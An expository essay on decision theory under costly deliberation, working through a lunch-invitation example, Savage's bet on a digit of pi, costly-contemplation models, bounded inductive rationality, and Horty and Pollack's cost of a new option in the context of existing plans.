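# Rational choice when an option's value has to be worked out

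## What it means for utilities and probabilities to be given

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy, and much work in artificial intelligence builds on it. A person who follows it lists her options and gives each possible result a utility, which measures how strongly she prefers it, and a probability, which measures how likely it is. She then picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each result by its probability. The arithmetic is easy once she has the numbers, but finding them can take most of the effort, and theorists disagree about what she should do before she has them. Some hold that the theory already covers this case. Others propose that she judge a new option against the plans she has already made, weigh the effort of thinking like any other disadvantage, or stop searching once she finds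 something good enough.

Suppose a friend invites a woman to lunch on Saturday in a town eighty kilometres away. She knows how much she would enjoy the lunch, but not how much trouble it would be to go, because she hasn't planned how she would travel or who would look after her son. To learn whether the lunch is worth the trouble, she must first work out how much trouble it is, and that will take up part of her evening.

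### The decision table

Suppose she has done the planning and settled on the train. Decision theorists would describe her choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are her options. States are ways the world might be that she can't control and that affect how things turn out. An outcome is what she ends up with, given an act and a state. Her one remaining worry is that engineers may close the line on Saturday, in which case she would have to take a slow bus. She puts the probability that the line will be open at 0.8.

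| | Line open (probability 0.8) | Line closed (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Lunch after an easy train journey (utility 10) | Lunch after a long bus ride (utility 0) |
| Decline | Quiet Saturday at home (utility 6) | Quiet Saturday at home (utility 6) |

The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*s*) u(*a*, *s*), summing over all states *s*,

where p(*s*) is the probability of state *s* and u(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome that *a* brings about in that state. Accepting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Declining has 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 6. She should accept.

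Her ranking of the outcomes would not have been enough to settle this. If the quiet Saturday had a utility of 9, she would still rank it between the two lunches, but declining would now be better than accepting, by 9 to 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a similar case about carrying an umbrella, in which two utility scales rank the outcomes in the same order but lead to opposite advice. The relative distances between utilities therefore matter, but the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as it is for temperature scales. If the guest multiplies all her utilities by 5 and adds 20, accepting comes to 60 and declining to 50, so the advice is the same. Most decision theorists today read these numbers as a measure of preference, whereas the classical utilitarians read them as amounts of pleasure or happiness.

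### Getting the numbers from preferences

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known method for deriving a utility such as the 6 in 1944, though the philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested much the same method in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with lotteries. In our example, the best outcome, the easy-train lunch, has a utility of 10, and the worst, the bus-ride lunch, has a utility of 0. The guest chooses between a quiet Saturday for certain and a lottery that yields the easy-train lunch with probability *q* and the bus-ride lunch otherwise. She will take the lottery when *q* is close to 1 and stay at home when it is close to 0. If she is indifferent when *q* is 0.6, the quiet Saturday has a utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

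The method assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, which a sceptic might well deny. Von Neumann and Morgenstern met the doubt by starting from her preferences and imposing four axioms on them:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
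- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes a chance *p* of B, with C otherwise, at least as much as the same chance of A, with C otherwise.

They proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Any two such functions differ only in their zero point and unit.

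Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with stated probabilities, as in a casino, but nobody tells the guest the probability that engineers will close the line. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) derived probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, considers the main difference between the two theories to be that Savage's probabilities are internal to the decision maker, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's are independent of her.

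The guest's choices can reveal her beliefs. If she can receive a prize either when the line is open or when it is closed, and she chooses open, she thinks that event is more likely, provided the prize is worth the same to her either way. Comparing the event with a known chance gives her probability as a number. If she is indifferent between receiving the prize if the line is open and receiving it if any of 80 chosen tickets out of 100 wins a fair draw, her probability that the line is open is 0.8. Savage stated seven postulates that allow probabilities to be inferred from preferences in this way. One is the sure-thing principle, under which her preference between two acts should not depend on states where both have the same outcome. Another requires that the states divide finely enough to allow comparisons like the one with the tickets. Savage derived a single probability function and a utility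 function, unique except for the choice of zero and unit, from preferences that satisfy all seven postulates. Ranking acts by the expected utility calculated from these functions reproduces those preferences.

### What the theorems prove and what they presuppose

Mathematicians call such a result a representation theorem. It proves that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. The proof starts from the preferences and shows that suitable numbers exist, but it doesn't show how the person came by her preferences or whether she ever calculated anything. The guest's 6 means that she is indifferent between the option with that utility and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of the better lunch. She regards accepting as a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the better lunch. When the formula ranks accepting higher, it combines judgements that she had already made.

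That can still be useful. Savage meant to use his postulates to check his own decisions for consistency and, where he could, "to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones". A guest who is sure of her judgements about simple lotteries can use them to work out a more complicated choice, but she has to make those simple judgements first.

Completeness requires a great many preferences. Savage's acts include every possible assignment of outcomes to states, so the guest must also rank impossible acts, such as one that gives her an easy train journey on a day when the line is closed. Even among options that make sense, she may have no view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Some economists avoid the difficulty by equating preference with choice. Since a person always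 ends up choosing something, her preferences are then complete. But a preference that exists only once she chooses can't help her decide. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choice, and many of them don't think it is irrational to lack one. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other requirements.

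Utility theory does not require completeness, the assumption that any two alternatives are comparable. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without it. But utilities then lose some of their meaning. Any two numbers can be compared, even when the guest cannot compare the options they are assigned to, and in that case a difference in utility does not indicate a preference.

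The theorems also need outcomes that someone has described in full. Faria stresses that everything that motivates a decision maker has to go into the consequences, and her thesis argues that this is a mistake for motives such as hope. The guest has a more basic difficulty, which is that she cannot describe the outcome "lunch after a long bus ride" until she knows what the trip involves. If she hates arriving tired, or would have to break a promise to her son, the description has to include that, and the 0 has to reflect it. The standard theory also evaluates options in isolation, so it does not have her consider what else she has planned for the day. *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans* (Horty and Pollack, 2001) sets out to change this.

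### Small worlds

Savage treated a whole plan as one act. "Accept, take the train, and if the line is closed ask a neighbour for a lift" would be a single row of the table, and by choosing it the guest would settle every later decision in advance. Savage summed up this approach in the proverb "Look before you leap" and its rival in "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first approach means choosing one minutely detailed policy for the rest of one's life, after considering every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought that even planning a picnic that way was beyond human power.

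He still kept the principle. He argued that crossing a bridge when one comes to it means confining attention to a problem small enough that one can look before leaping. He called such a simplified problem a small world, and he thought that his theory was realistic, if at all, only for problems of this kind. He could not give a general rule for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice depended on judgement and experience.

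A small world leaves out distinctions, and some of them affect what the outcomes are worth. Savage imagined a man named Jones who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. On the simplest analysis, Jones is choosing among three sure enjoyments. But the convertible will suit him much better if he gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm place, and he will regret buying either car if illness in the family leaves him short of cash. So an outcome in the small world is, on a fuller description, another act with uncertain results. Savage doubted that real life ever comes close to a true consequence, a result with no further uncertainty.

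He went on to ask when the numbers from a small world agree with those from the fuller description, and found that obeying the axioms is not enough. Suppose Jones thinks a fine summer and a wet one equally likely, and that a convertible would add 3 units of utility in a fine summer and 1 in a wet one. Asked to stake a convertible on the weather, he will pick the fine summer, because he would get more out of the car then. An observer who counts "a convertible" as a single prize will read his bets as showing a probability of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 for a fine summer, when his actual probability is 0.5. In general, if *h* and *g* are small-world outcomes and Jones prefers *h*, the probability that his small-world preferences reveal for an event B is

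Q(B) = P(B) × E(*h* − *g* given B) / E(*h* − *g*),

where P is his probability in the fuller description and E is an average of utilities under P. Q and P agree only when the advantage of *h* over *g* is the same on average given B as it is overall. Jones could pass every test of consistency within his small world and still have the wrong probabilities, so consistency is weak evidence that he has worked out enough of the detail.

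Becoming consistent also takes effort. The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls Savage's meeting with the French economist Maurice Allais, who had devised a pair of choices that most people answer inconsistently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many of the same people prefer a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets to one that pays $2,400 on 34. Yet the two choices differ only in 66 tickets that pay the same whichever option the person takes: $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under the independence axiom, those tickets should not affect the person's preference. Savage's own answers conflicted in this way, and he changed them when he learned of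 it.

Binmore considers such revision the real work of rational choice, and complains that economists forget it because the formal theory begins after it has ended. In a small world, a person can consider beforehand everything she might learn and adjust her snap judgements until they are consistent, but in a large world, such as scientific research, she would never finish. Binmore argues persuasively that the axioms describe preferences after revision is complete. His argument leaves open whether they are also a sound standard for someone still revising, as Savage thought when he corrected himself.

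### Facts, conclusions and preferences

The guest who has not yet drawn up her table may be missing facts about the world. She does not know whether the line will be open, and she would have to phone to find out, because thinking will not tell her. She may also be missing conclusions that she could reach by thought alone. She has the timetable, the fares and her son's football fixtures, and the cheapest way of making the trip follows from them, but she has not spent the half hour it would take to work it out. And she may lack settled preferences. Even with every fact in hand and the route planned, she could still be undecided about whether an afternoon with her friend is worth giving up a day at home.

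The finished table represents the missing fact by the probability 0.8. But it doesn't show that one call to the railway would move that probability close to 1 or 0, unless the guest added a row for calling first.

The table has no place for conclusions the agent has not yet reached. The standard theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent would know the cheapest route as soon as she had the timetable. Savage acknowledged in a footnote that a person whose behaviour is logical cannot be uncertain about a decidable mathematical proposition, such as the value of any digit of pi, however remote. He later remarked that someone who believed everything the axioms of mathematics imply would have no need to study mathematics.

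The completeness axiom rules out unsettled preferences. Each cell of the table holds only one number, so a 6 that the guest is sure of looks the same as a 6 she made up to finish the exercise.

Researchers who drop one of these assumptions often keep the rest. *Probability Estimation in face of Irrelevant Information* (Grove and Koller, 2013) describes a program that delivers packages around a town by freeway, by city roads, on foot or by post. The program has to estimate the probabilities of heavy traffic and rain from records of earlier decisions, using a statistical test to find which details of the present case, such as the day of the week, it can safely ignore. But the utilities in its decision table are "given in advance", so it does not have to work out how long the drive takes on a congested road. Grove and Koller also set aside the planning problem of how to carry out each delivery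 method.

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) identify the same omission in decision theory as a whole. They observe that artificial-intelligence researchers had mostly studied how to find a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal, while decision theorists had studied how to weigh alternatives that were already specified. In decision theory, they write, "a completed means-end analysis is implicit in the specification of the competing alternatives". The guest, for example, has to find the train and arrange for someone to mind her son before "accept" can be a row with utilities in it. They also point out that calculating expected utilities takes time, and that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the agent's assumptions. The cheap train tickets may sell out while the guest is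 still comparing routes.

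## The case that the standard theory needs no repair

A defender of expected-utility theory can agree that someone has to do the means-end analysis but deny that the theory should include it. On this view, the theory describes a person's preferences when they are consistent. How the guest forms her preferences, whether by comparing timetables or by asking her sister, is a matter for psychologists, or for engineers if the agent is a machine.

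### Two readings of utility

Many people first learn expected utility as a recipe: find the probabilities and utilities, multiply, add, and choose the act with the highest total. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, calls this the naive reading. He points out that justifications of the theory "generally work in the opposite way". Savage and Jeffrey began with an agent's preferences among acts and calculated the probabilities and utilities those preferences imply. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, quotes this passage because he needs a quantity that an artificial agent can use while it deliberates. He calls that quantity "desirability" and leaves "utility" to the decision theorists, who use it to represent a preference ordering. He adds that, on the standard interpretation, decision theory does not aim to give agents a recipe.

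This constructivist reading treats utilities and probabilities as constructions out of preferences. If it is right, the complaint that the guest cannot look up the utility of the bus-ride lunch fails. The lunch has no utility until she has preferences about it, so the theory cannot have assumed that she knew its utility.

This answer leaves the constructivist less able to criticize people's choices. Suppose an observer assigns the guest the utilities 10, 6 and 0 and the probability 0.8, and then sees her decline the invitation. He can conclude only that he assigned her the wrong numbers, not that she made a mistake. Easwaran remarks that maximizing expected utility then becomes a conceptual necessity rather than something she ought to do. She can still go wrong by having preferences that no set of numbers fits, as many people do in Allais's pair of choices. A defender might reply that she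 can use her firmest preferences to fix the numbers and then correct her other preferences to match, much as Savage did. Easwaran doubts that one can always find a subset of preferences large enough to fix the numbers, and he sees no obvious reason why that subset should take priority over the others.

Realists hold that utilities and probabilities are psychological quantities. A utility is how much the guest wants something, and a probability is how confident she is that it will happen. She has these attitudes before she prefers accepting to declining, and they explain that preference. Realists therefore need a way to find out what the quantities are, and representation theorems may not provide one. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems do not establish what degrees of belief and utilities are, or show that people should maximize expected utility.

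*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses a related difficulty, which the philosopher Lyle Zynda raised in 2000. Whenever probabilities and expected utility fit a person's preferences, some other kind of belief, combined with some other rule, fits them equally well. Suppose the guest's confidence runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain, so that a probability *p* becomes 9*p* + 1. Her confidence that the line will be open is 8.2, and her confidence that it will be closed is 2.8. These numbers break the laws of probability because they add up to 11, while certainty is 10. But suppose she subtracts 1 from each number before using it as a weight. Accepting then scores 7.2 × 10 + 1.8 × 0 = 72, and declining scores 7.2 × 6 + 1.8 × 6 = 54. Every score is nine times the expected utility, so her ranking of options never changes. We can't tell from her preferences alone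 which description fits her mind, or whether the two are just different notations for the same state, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Realism would at least give the guest something to consult before she decides, but consulting it takes effort. Cariani notes that an option's overall desirability depends on many other things, and we can't generally assume an agent knows it without effort. So the realist still faces the problem the constructivist avoided.

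Most decision theorists judge an action by the agent's preferences over whole outcomes. *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) argues that they should judge it by the agent's more basic desires, which concern features of outcomes. The guest wants to see her friend, to rest, and to have her son looked after. Her preference between the lunch and the quiet Saturday has to combine these desires, and it may combine them badly, especially if people often construct their preferences at the moment of choice, as many psychologists believe. Thoma concludes that the standard requirements bind only agents who also want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations. If she is right to start from desires, a person can have consistent preferences that serve her desires poorly, and working out what an option is worth is part of practical rationality after all.

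### A standard for choices and a procedure for making them

Defenders also distinguish a standard, which sorts choices into better and worse ones, from a procedure, which is a series of steps for making a choice. Thoma quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who wrote in 1999 that normative decision theory aims to establish "a general standard of rationality" for choosing means to ends. In chess, for instance, a move is best if no other move leads to a better result against perfect play. This standard is clear, but no human player could follow it as a procedure, because she would have to examine too many positions.

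If the guest accepts every lunch invitation within two hours' travel, she can decide in a few seconds. In the table with the open and closed railway line, accepting was worth 8 and declining 6, so her rule gives the right answer. Comparing routes until midnight would have given the same answer. The table ranks accepting above declining whichever method she uses, so a defender can say that the theory never required her to spend the evening comparing routes.

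This gives a limited agent some guidance. The guest can quickly check a few related judgements for consistency. She can also compare procedures by how well they do over many decisions. Suppose she expects ten invitations like this one, and that a right choice is worth 8 and a wrong one 6. If careful planning always leads to the right choice but the effort takes away 3, it yields 8 − 3 = 5 per invitation. If the two-hour rule takes no effort and goes wrong twice in ten, it yields an average of (8 × 8 + 2 × 6) / 10 = 7.6, so she should use the rule.

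However, the original table did not include the 3 units of effort. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes the statistician I. J. Good's 1971 distinction between type I rationality, which is perfect, and type II rationality, which accounts for the effort of deliberating. A defender who recommends the two-hour rule has moved from type I to type II, which is the change many critics of the standard theory want.

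It is also unclear whether an agent does well by getting as close as it can to the ideal. Russell and Subramanian suspect, though they have no proof, that simple designs for calculating the ideal choice with unlimited time are poor starting points for building an agent that makes the best use of limited computing power. For example, a program that compares every route to the lunch may have little in common with a good program that has to answer within a second.

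### Inferring the cost of thinking from choices

Economists can infer the cost of thinking from people's choices, as von Neumann and Morgenstern inferred utilities, without asking anyone to report it. In *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, Ergin and Sarver (2010) imagine tossing a coin to decide which of two restaurants to take someone to. One serves tuna and salmon, the other filet mignon and ribeye. The diner can order after the toss, or write down beforehand what she would order at each restaurant. If she finds it tiring to work out what she feels like eating, she will prefer to wait, because she would use only half of a plan made in advance. Ergin and Sarver call this preference "aversion to contingent planning".

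Suppose one of the seafood dishes would suit her mood and give her a utility of 10, the other would give her 4, and before thinking she considers each equally likely to be the right one. Ordering without thinking is then worth 7. If thinking lowers her utility by 2 but always identifies the right dish, thinking first is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so she thinks. Suppose the steak restaurant works the same way. If she hears the result of the toss before she plans, her evening is worth 8. If she has to plan for both restaurants before the toss, thinking about both menus is worth 10 − 4 = 6, thinking about one is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 − 2 = 6.5, and thinking about neither is worth 7. She therefore skips the thinking, and her evening is worth 1 less than if she had heard the result first. If thinking didn't lower her utility, the evening would be worth 10 either way.

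An economist can infer her thinking cost of 2 from her preferences. He asks her to choose a dish from the seafood menu before she knows whether she will get it, which happens with probability α, or a bowl of soup instead. Thinking improves her order by 3 units when she gets the dish, so it gains her 3α on average, and she will think only if 3α exceeds 2. The value she places on the offer therefore changes at a different rate once α passes 2/3. The economist can locate this kink by finding which plain lotteries she considers as good as the offer, and then calculate the cost as 3 × 2/3 = 2. Ergin and Sarver explain that such kinks mark a change in how the person contemplates.

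The diner's preferences here are over menus, meaning sets of options from which she will choose later. Ergin and Sarver represent the value of a menu *A* as

V(*A*) = max over *G* of { E[value of the best option in *A*, given what *G* reveals] − c(*G*) },

where *G* is a way of contemplating, c(*G*) is its cost, and E is an average over the tastes she might turn out to have. They prove that preferences over menus fit this formula exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. Her ranking of menus must be complete, transitive and continuous. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she must also like it at least as much as having to plan for both. Replacing the soup with some other fixed dish, while keeping α the same, must not change how she ranks the menus that come with it. And adding options must never make a menu worse, because Ergin and Sarver assume that reading a menu costs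 nothing and that she can ignore any dish on it.

Economists can use this method to compare people. If Beth prefers a menu to a plain lottery whenever Ann does, and sometimes when Ann does not, then Beth has the lower cost of contemplation. But an observer can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. Suppose that Ann, after thinking, will value one dish at 2 and two others at −1 each with probability 1/3, or the first at −1 and the others at 1/2 each with probability 2/3. Carol will value the first dish at 1 and the others at −1/2 each with probability 2/3, or the first at −2 and the others at 1 each with probability 1/3. Multiplying the utilities by their probabilities gives the same products for both women, so they rank all menus alike if their contemplation costs are the same. The observer also can't detect a cost that a person bears however she contemplates, because her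 choices determine the cost function only up to its unit and an added constant.

Ergin and Sarver's diner always chooses the best amount of contemplation, which looks harder than choosing between tuna and salmon. They respond with the economist Barton Lipman's remark that a theorist who starts from an agent's behaviour and translates it into a model of information processing is only describing what the agent already does, so it makes no sense to ask whether the agent can do it. This is a good answer for an economist who wants to describe the diner. But the diner herself may still be wondering whether to start thinking, while under the axioms she already has a complete ranking of menus that reflects the answer.

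In this model, a smaller menu is never strictly better than a larger one that contains it. *The price of flexibility* (Ortoleva, 2013) studies people who prefer smaller menus because choosing from a large one takes more thought. Ortoleva's 2008 working paper gives the example of a customer choosing a phone company. The first company offers three calling plans, the second offers those and three more, and the third offers forty, including those six. The customer may well like the second company best. Suppose the three selections would be worth 10, 13 and 15 to her if choosing took no effort, and the effort of choosing reduces these values by 1, 2 and 9. They are then worth 9, 11 and 6.

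Ortoleva calls the ranking that ignores effort the customer's genuine preference. The customer is thinking averse if, whenever she genuinely prefers a single option to a menu, she also prefers it once effort counts, since taking a single option requires no thought. An observer sees only the ranking that includes effort. To separate genuine preference from the cost of thinking, Ortoleva uses lotteries over menus in which she must plan a choice from each menu before she learns which one she will get. He then represents a menu's value as its genuine value minus a thinking cost, which is zero for a single option. Under further axioms, the thinking cost splits into a search cost, which grows with the number of options, and the cost of finding out her own tastes.

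Ortoleva cites a 2006 experiment by Salgado as evidence that such people exist. Participants had to choose one of 50 lotteries, but they could first let a computer cut the set to five, picked at random and unseen. Forty-eight percent accepted, compared with 32 percent when the original set had 25 lotteries. Because the draw was random, participants couldn't have taken the short list for an expert's selection.

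Ortoleva also acknowledges that his model covers the thought the guest will need when she chooses from a menu, but not the thought she needs to rank the menus. To capture that, he would have to observe her preferences over menus of menus, and so on. This limit matters here because the guest is still at the earlier stage, trying to decide whether the trip is worth planning.

### Savage's bet on a digit of pi

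Savage raised the hardest objection himself. In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), he considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, she must compute the digit, even if that costs more than she could win.

Suppose she wins $10 for naming the digit correctly and nothing otherwise. Without computing, she thinks each of the ten digits equally likely.

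| | Computing costs $15 | Computing costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name a digit at once | 0.1 × 10 = $1 | 0.1 × 10 = $1 |
| Compute the digit, then name it | 10 − 15 = −$5 | 10 − 2 = $8 |

She should guess if computing costs $15 and compute if it costs $2. The two options are equally good when it costs $9.

The standard theory does not lead to this advice. Suppose the digit is 7. The definition of pi implies this, so an agent who satisfies the axioms gives it a probability of 1. For such an agent, naming 7 at once is worth $10, and computing first is worth less because computing has a cost. A real person has to compute the digit or guess it, and a guess will be right one time in ten.

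The example undermines a natural defence of the theory, that thinking can be added to the decision table as one more act. The guest can add a row for phoning the railway, because the axioms allow her to be uncertain whether the line will be open. They do not allow her to be uncertain about a digit of pi or the cheapest route to the lunch, so within the theory she can gain nothing by working either out. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

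### Letting thought change probabilities

Most people would give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of about 1/10, as Yuan (2016) does in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* for the digit of pi in place 10¹⁰⁰. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who like Savage regarded probability as a degree of belief, allowed for this kind of uncertainty. In his 1974 preface, a passage of which is reproduced in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he counted as uncertain the things that a person could settle by computation or deduction but for which "we are not willing or able to make the effort".

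The estimate is reasonable, but it breaks the usual rules of coherence. If the digit is 7, "the digit is 3" should have a probability of 0 because it contradicts the definition of pi. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can sell her a $1 ticket that pays $10 if the digit is 3, and he is certain to keep her dollar.

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* relaxes the demand for coherence so that it depends on what a person knows, not on everything that follows from it. A person can know one statement, know that it implies another, and still not know the second because she has never put the two together. Until she does, the second may be false as far as she knows. The bettor can therefore coherently give each possible digit a probability of 1/10. When she computes the digit, she rules out nine possibilities and the probability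 of the tenth rises to 1, although she has observed nothing new. The bookmaker can still beat her, but only because he knows something she doesn't, as he could if he had phoned the railway and she had not.

Good had a similar idea. His "dynamic probability" is an estimate that changes as a person thinks, even without new evidence. For example, a chess position already determines the result of perfect play, but a player's estimate of her chances shifts as she examines more moves. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Good's dynamic probabilities and utilities can't obey the standard axioms. Those axioms require logically equivalent statements to have equal probability, and an agent has to compute to discover which statements are equivalent. Before doing the sum, the guest might give a probability of 0.6 to the claim that three tickets at €17.40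 cost less than €52. They cost €52.20, so the axioms require a probability of 0.

Hacking and Good allow for the bettor's state of mind, but relaxing the coherence requirement leaves few grounds for criticizing her. If she gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.9 for no reason, her ten probabilities can still add up to 1. Relaxing the requirement also doesn't help her decide whether the computation is worth $15, because for that she needs to estimate the value of computation.

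### Judging estimates by their record

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) drop the assumption of logical omniscience but still find grounds to criticize an agent based on its record. Their agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it sees its options, chooses one, and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then receives the reward for that option, but doesn't learn what rewards the others would have given.

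First, the agent must not overestimate its rewards. If its estimate in round *t* is *e*ₜ and its reward is *r*ₜ, the average of *e*ₜ − *r*ₜ must not stay above zero in the long run. An agent could satisfy this by choosing badly and expecting little, so Oesterheld and colleagues add a requirement about hypotheses. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and attaches a predicted reward, called its promise. If a hypothesis's promise keeps exceeding the agent's own estimate, the agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if it tests it again and again by following its recommendation, and the rewards on those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

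Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to pi. In each round, the agent can take a sure payment *x*, which varies, or a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of pi, 0 or 1. They assume that the agent can't predict these digits any better than coin tosses. Suppose a hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.9 each time. After 100 tests, it will have earned about 50 against promises totaling 90. This shortfall keeps growing, so the agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis. A hypothesis that promises 0.45 will also have earned about 50, but against promises totaling 45. The agent can't go on rejecting that one, so its estimates must eventually reach at least 0.45. The same argument works for 0.49, 0.499 and so on, which pushes the estimates up to 0.5.

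Another hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly *x*. This promise is always accurate, so the agent's estimates must also reach *x*. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, it has to earn at least the larger of 0.5 and *x*. Because the digits are unpredictable, it can do this only by taking the bet when *x* is below 0.5 and the sure payment when *x* is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The agent therefore learns the sensible policy that Savage's theory could not recommend, without computing the digits.

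To show that a computer could meet both requirements, Oesterheld and colleagues describe an auction among the hypotheses, in which none can bid more than its budget. The highest bidder decides what the agent does in that round, pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that it can bid again, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, and the agent's average overestimation shrinks with it. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. However, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent can meet the requirements within the time limit they set for the hypotheses.

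Oesterheld and colleagues also prove some general guarantees for agents that meet their requirements. If the agent can easily identify an option that is certain to pay at least some amount in each round, its average reward will in the long run be at least the average of those amounts. If an option's rewards look random to an agent with its computing power, it will earn at least their mean. These results hold even in a case where logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose the agent can take a sure 1/2, or an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program takes the sure 1/2 and pays 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that always takes the better option would know its own choice. If it were going to take the sure 1/2, the other option would be better, and if it were going to take the other option, the sure 1/2 would be better, so no such agent can exist. This paradox comes from assuming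 that the agent's thinking is already complete, whereas Savage had feared one from allowing for the effort of thinking. An agent that meets the requirements learns to take the sure 1/2 almost every time.

All these guarantees concern the long run. The agent need not treat the digits as coin tosses at the start, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that their theory does not supply the odds at which to bet on a mathematical conjecture today. Some writers have justified maximizing expected utility by showing that a person who does so will almost certainly do well over enough independent choices. Easwaran objects that a good series can contain bad choices, and that results about infinite series may have little bearing on the few choices a person actually makes. His objection applies to these guarantees too, since the guest may learn over years which of her quick estimates to trust but has to answer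 this invitation by Friday.

The theory also limits how long the hypotheses can run, but it doesn't subtract the cost of that time from the rewards. An agent may learn to value the bet on pi correctly at 0.5 and still have no way to decide whether computing the digit would be worth $2 or $15.

A defender of the standard theory can still use the axioms to describe someone who has finished thinking, and to find conflicts among the judgements of someone who has not. The economists' results strengthen her position, because they show that the effort of thinking can have a detectable effect on consistent choices. But she must concede that the axioms are the wrong standard for someone who could learn more by thinking. By that standard, the bettor who guesses a digit to save $15 has fallen short, even though Savage himself considered the computation wasteful.

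## Working out what an option costs when plans are already in place

The bettor can find out which answer is right by computing a digit of pi, but a guest who spends half an hour with the timetable learns only how much trouble the trip would be.

*Agents for Dynamic Plan Management* (Pollack, 2001) concentrates on cases like this. Pollack, a computer scientist who had written about planning with Bratman, wrote it as a report to the US Air Force on software that helps people manage their plans. Her account of how to evaluate an option comes from her work with the philosopher John Horty. She considers decision theory a rich basis for the task, but objects that it takes the utility of an outcome as given, although an agent often can't tell at once how desirable an option is overall. She also objects that it doesn't account for computational limits, whereas she and Horty want a method that a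 machine could carry out.

The constructivist reading of utility may resolve the first complaint for a theorist, but an engineer's program still has to calculate something before it can rank one option above another.

According to *There's More to Life Than Making Plans* (Pollack and Horty, 1999), researchers who wrote planning programs had long assumed that an agent's goals were "fixed and categorical", so their programs never had to decide whether a goal was worth the effort.

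### Cost in context

Horty and Pollack start with an option that the agent can obtain only by carrying out a plan. The agent knows the option's benefit, but has to work out what the plan would cost and compare the two. Suppose it measures both in euros, so that they are on the same scale, and counts the benefit as the most it would pay for the result.

They also take from Bratman the idea that an agent with limited resources always has some plans already, and should evaluate a new option against them. Pollack's example is a traveller who has to catch a plane tomorrow afternoon and hasn't decided whether to take a taxi or a shuttle van to the airport. She is then invited to a lunchtime meeting. If the meeting is at her office and likely to run late, attending may rule out the van. If it is at an airport hotel, she will be going that way anyway.

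Pollack calls what the agent has to assess the option's cost in context. We can define it as the cost of the cheapest way to carry out the old and new plans together, minus the cost of the cheapest way to carry out the old plans alone:

cost in context of *N* = c(*E* and *N*) − c(*E*),

where *E* stands for the existing plans, *N* for the plan that the new option requires, and c for the cost of the cheapest way to carry out the plans in brackets.

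Pollack's example has no prices. Suppose, for illustration, that the van costs €20 each way and the taxi €50.

| | Catching the plane only | Catching the plane and attending | Cost in context | Travel cost in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch at the office | €20 (van) | €50 (taxi) | €30 | €0 |
| Lunch at the airport hotel | €20 (van) | €20 (earlier van) | €0 | €40 (van there and back) |

Suppose either lunch would be worth €25 to her. If she has no plane to catch, she should attend the office lunch, since she will be there anyway, and decline the hotel lunch, which would cost her €40 in fares. If she has a plane to catch, she should decline the office lunch, which would cost her €30, and attend the hotel lunch, which adds nothing to her fare.

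The cost in context can be negative. If the hosts at the office send their guests to the airport in a free car, the traveller saves €20 by attending, and she should go even if she expects to be slightly bored.

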